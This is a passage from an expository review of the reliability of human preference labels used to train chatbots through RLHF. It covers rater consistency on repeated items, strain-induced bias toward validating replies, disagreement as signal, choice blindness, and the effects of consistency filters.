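Having raters judge the same item twice is a more direct test. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people came back after three days and compared the same pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Guessing would give about 41% rather than 50%, because a returning rater could also call the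 pair a tie, as raters did in 18% of the main study's judgments.

In the section on theory, careful raters with settled opinions repeated almost every answer, while raters torn 73–27 between two answers repeated only about 61%. The 68% is closer to the rate for torn raters, at least for a question as personal as how much a chatbot should use what it remembers about someone. Lapses in attention would also lower the rate, and ten people are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

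Raters gave much more stable answers on a different task in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where they judged on a five-point scale how similar two responses were. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no score moved by more than one point. Yet different raters agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity. Raters who repeat their own answers but disagree with each other are probably applying different standards, so asking them to be more careful won't make them agree.

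### Raters under strain

Answers can also shift because the rater's circumstances have changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained distress changes what raters reward. They predict that strained raters will increasingly favour replies that immediately validate the user's feelings and delay advice. The distress might come from prompts about abuse or self-harm, or from content moderation that the same raters do on other days.

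Suppose a share f of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating reply by δ. If p is the probability without strain, the recorded share is:

p + fδ

With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a pair that should split 50–50 splits 53–47, and the fitted score gap rises from 0 to 0.12. This shift is tiny for one pair, but it would recur on every pair of the same kind, and policy training can magnify it. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of producing the favoured reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. For λ = 0.1, that is a factor of about 3.3.

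Hiring more raters would not remove the shift. Raters who share an employer and a stream of distressing prompts may also err together, which makes the shift harder to measure. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured f, δ or the correlation in preference data.

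The paper proposes ways to test for the effect but reports no evidence of it. The documented strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Only one of the five predictions is directly about raters, namely that their preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing content, and testing it requires companies' private records. The other four are about the replies of finished models, where a company's design choices or training data could produce the same patterns.

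The planned pilot would use 200 prompts to measure emotional style in three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open language model. It can test whether the measures work, but not whether strain affects raters, because GPT-4o rather than people rated the newly generated preference data used to train the model.

A company could test the idea more directly by giving raters the same pairs early and late in a shift, in random order. Fatigue alone should make raters change their answers in both directions, whereas the proposed bias would move answers mostly towards the validating reply, and mostly after distressing material.

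The closest data on working conditions come from people labelling the sentiment of tweets. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all the raters labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The paper suggests that academic pressure led raters to spread later batches over more days. But the delays were not assigned at random, so the difference could also reflect raters talking to each other when they worked at the same time, or later tweets being harder.

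### Disagreement as information

Other researchers object to treating disagreement as a fault, because it can reveal an ambiguous item or more than one sound interpretation. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on this tradition, which includes Aroyo and Welty's 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*. Its example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed.

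Twenty Malaysians judged chatbot replies to 107 prompts on local issues. Three people saw each prompt with three replies, marked each reply acceptable or not, and gave a short reason. For 85 prompts (79%), two or more replies were each accepted by at least two of the three people. A method that keeps only the most accepted reply would discard the other accepted replies.

The 79% reflects how readily participants accepted replies and can't show that the surviving replies represent distinct points of view. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies they saw. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The figure does give another reason to let raters call a tie.

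The written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, two of three people accepted a reply that every single-winner rule would drop. The recorded reason was that the reply explained the tension between national identity and workplace habits. But the researchers chose such examples as illustrations, and they published no second round of judgments to show whether people would give the same answers again.

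Li and colleagues also treat disagreement as information, using the same PluriHarms ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues filtered. More educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. These differences were systematic but small. Rater traits explained about 2% of the variance in scores, or 7% when interactions between traits were included. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), most of the disagreement came from stable differences between individual raters, such as how strict they were.

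### A six-to-four split

Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. Reply A says no, while Reply B, which is longer, talks through how to decide. Six raters prefer A and four prefer B. The table shows what further evidence we would probably see under each of five possible causes of this split.

| Cause of the split | Same raters, asked again | The four B raters' other labels | Written reasons |
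|---|---|---|---|
| Two settled views | All ten repeat their answer | They prefer gentle replies elsewhere | Name different standards |
| No preference | About five repeat | No pattern | Vague or interchangeable |
| Constructed answers, each rater leaning 60% to A | About five repeat | Little pattern | Change with the answer |
| Four raters always choose the longer reply | All ten repeat | They choose longer replies elsewhere | May never mention length |
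| Strain moved four raters from A to B | Six repeat and four switch to A once rested | They shift after distressing work | May sound sincere |

If all ten raters repeat their answers, they are unlikely to be guessing, because ten guessers would all do so only once in 1,024 tries. Repeated labels are much less useful for telling a weak preference from none. Raters who choose A 60% of the time repeat themselves 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessers. Telling these apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 6,800 repeated labels. About 270 labels from new raters, half of them collected with the two sides swapped, would be enough to tell a 60–40 split from an even one.

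Repeating an item can't show whether a rater's consistent answer reflects a settled view or a fixed habit. To tell these apart, the project needs to know who gave each label so that it can check the same person's other choices. For example, a rater who repeatedly chooses a gentle reply that is also the longer one may prefer gentleness or may habitually choose longer replies. That rater's choices on items where the blunt reply is longer would help distinguish the two. Demographic data would help less. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation in its data may come from how individuals react to particular items.

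Asking raters for reasons can expose a misreading, such as a rater who thought reply B recommended the loan. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. They then reviewed their own explanations and each other's. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that raters still stood by, and to 0.69 after the peer review. A label is probably a mistake if the rater who gave it later rejects it, but if only the peers reject it, they may have failed to appreciate an unusual reading.

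People can write convincing reasons for choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot replies and then justify each choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected reply as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply.

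The study shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence of a settled preference. It doesn't show that 91% of the choices were arbitrary, because the swap came after the choice and the page no longer showed the two replies side by side. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, even though they hadn't reported a swap. Asking for the reason before the choice, or while both replies are still on the screen, would at least make this kind of mix-up less likely.

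Even when the split is fully explained, the right label depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three such roles: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters stand in for the system's designers. If the designers wanted gentle advice, the six who chose A applied the wrong standard, even if their view was settled. If raters instead have the authority to decide how the system should behave, the project has to accommodate both views or justify choosing one.

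### Why one label per item cannot settle it

Many datasets contain a single label per item and no record of who gave it. These labels can't show whether raters have firm but different preferences or are each undecided. Suppose 10,000 questions like the one about the loan are each judged by a different person. If 60% of people always prefer the blunt reply and 40% always prefer the gentle one, each label has a 60% chance of favouring the blunt reply. The chance is the same if everyone is torn and picks the blunt reply 60% of the time. Collecting a million more labels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two cases, and neither would a better statistical model, unless the answer was built into its assumptions.

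If each person judged several similar questions, rater identities would show whether individual preferences are stable. A rater with a stable preference who chose the gentle reply once would keep choosing it. Repeated items would also show this, but only if the project recorded that both labels came from the same person. If the Playhouse team's repeat ratings all came from second raters, for example, they can measure disagreement between raters but not whether any rater would place the same marks again.

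Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack the repeats needed for such an audit. For new projects, they recommend showing raters 5% to 8% of their items again, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. In their example, 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who guesses but not to rank careful raters. With 20 repeats, an observed consistency rate of 80% has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points.

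### Whose answers a consistency filter removes

In PluriHarms, the raters the filter would remove gave lower harm scores on average. They may hold a more permissive view, in which case the filter would remove that view along with any noise. But carelessness could also explain the lower scores. Random scores on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50, so careless raters would look lenient on any request that others score at 80.

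Harmless requests would help distinguish raters who answer at random from those who are permissive. A question about which degrees senior bankers hold had an average harm score of 6. Raters answering at random would score it far too high, while permissive raters would score it as low as everyone else or lower.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and similar traits hardly predicted which raters were inconsistent. A project could drop half its raters for inconsistency, keep the same mix of ages and political views, and still end up with a stricter standard of harm. Checking the remaining raters' demographics would not reveal this change.

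Some raters also vary their answers for a reason. A rater who thinks the harm in a question about hacking depends on who is asking and how much detail they want will give very different scores to requests that a researcher considers equivalent. A rater who objects to the whole topic will give them all the same high score and pass the filter. Repeating a question word for word is fairer to the first rater because the wording stays fixed. If a project still has to exclude people, it can first compare their average labels with everyone else's. If theirs are clearly higher or lower, the filter is changing the labeling standard as well as reducing noise.
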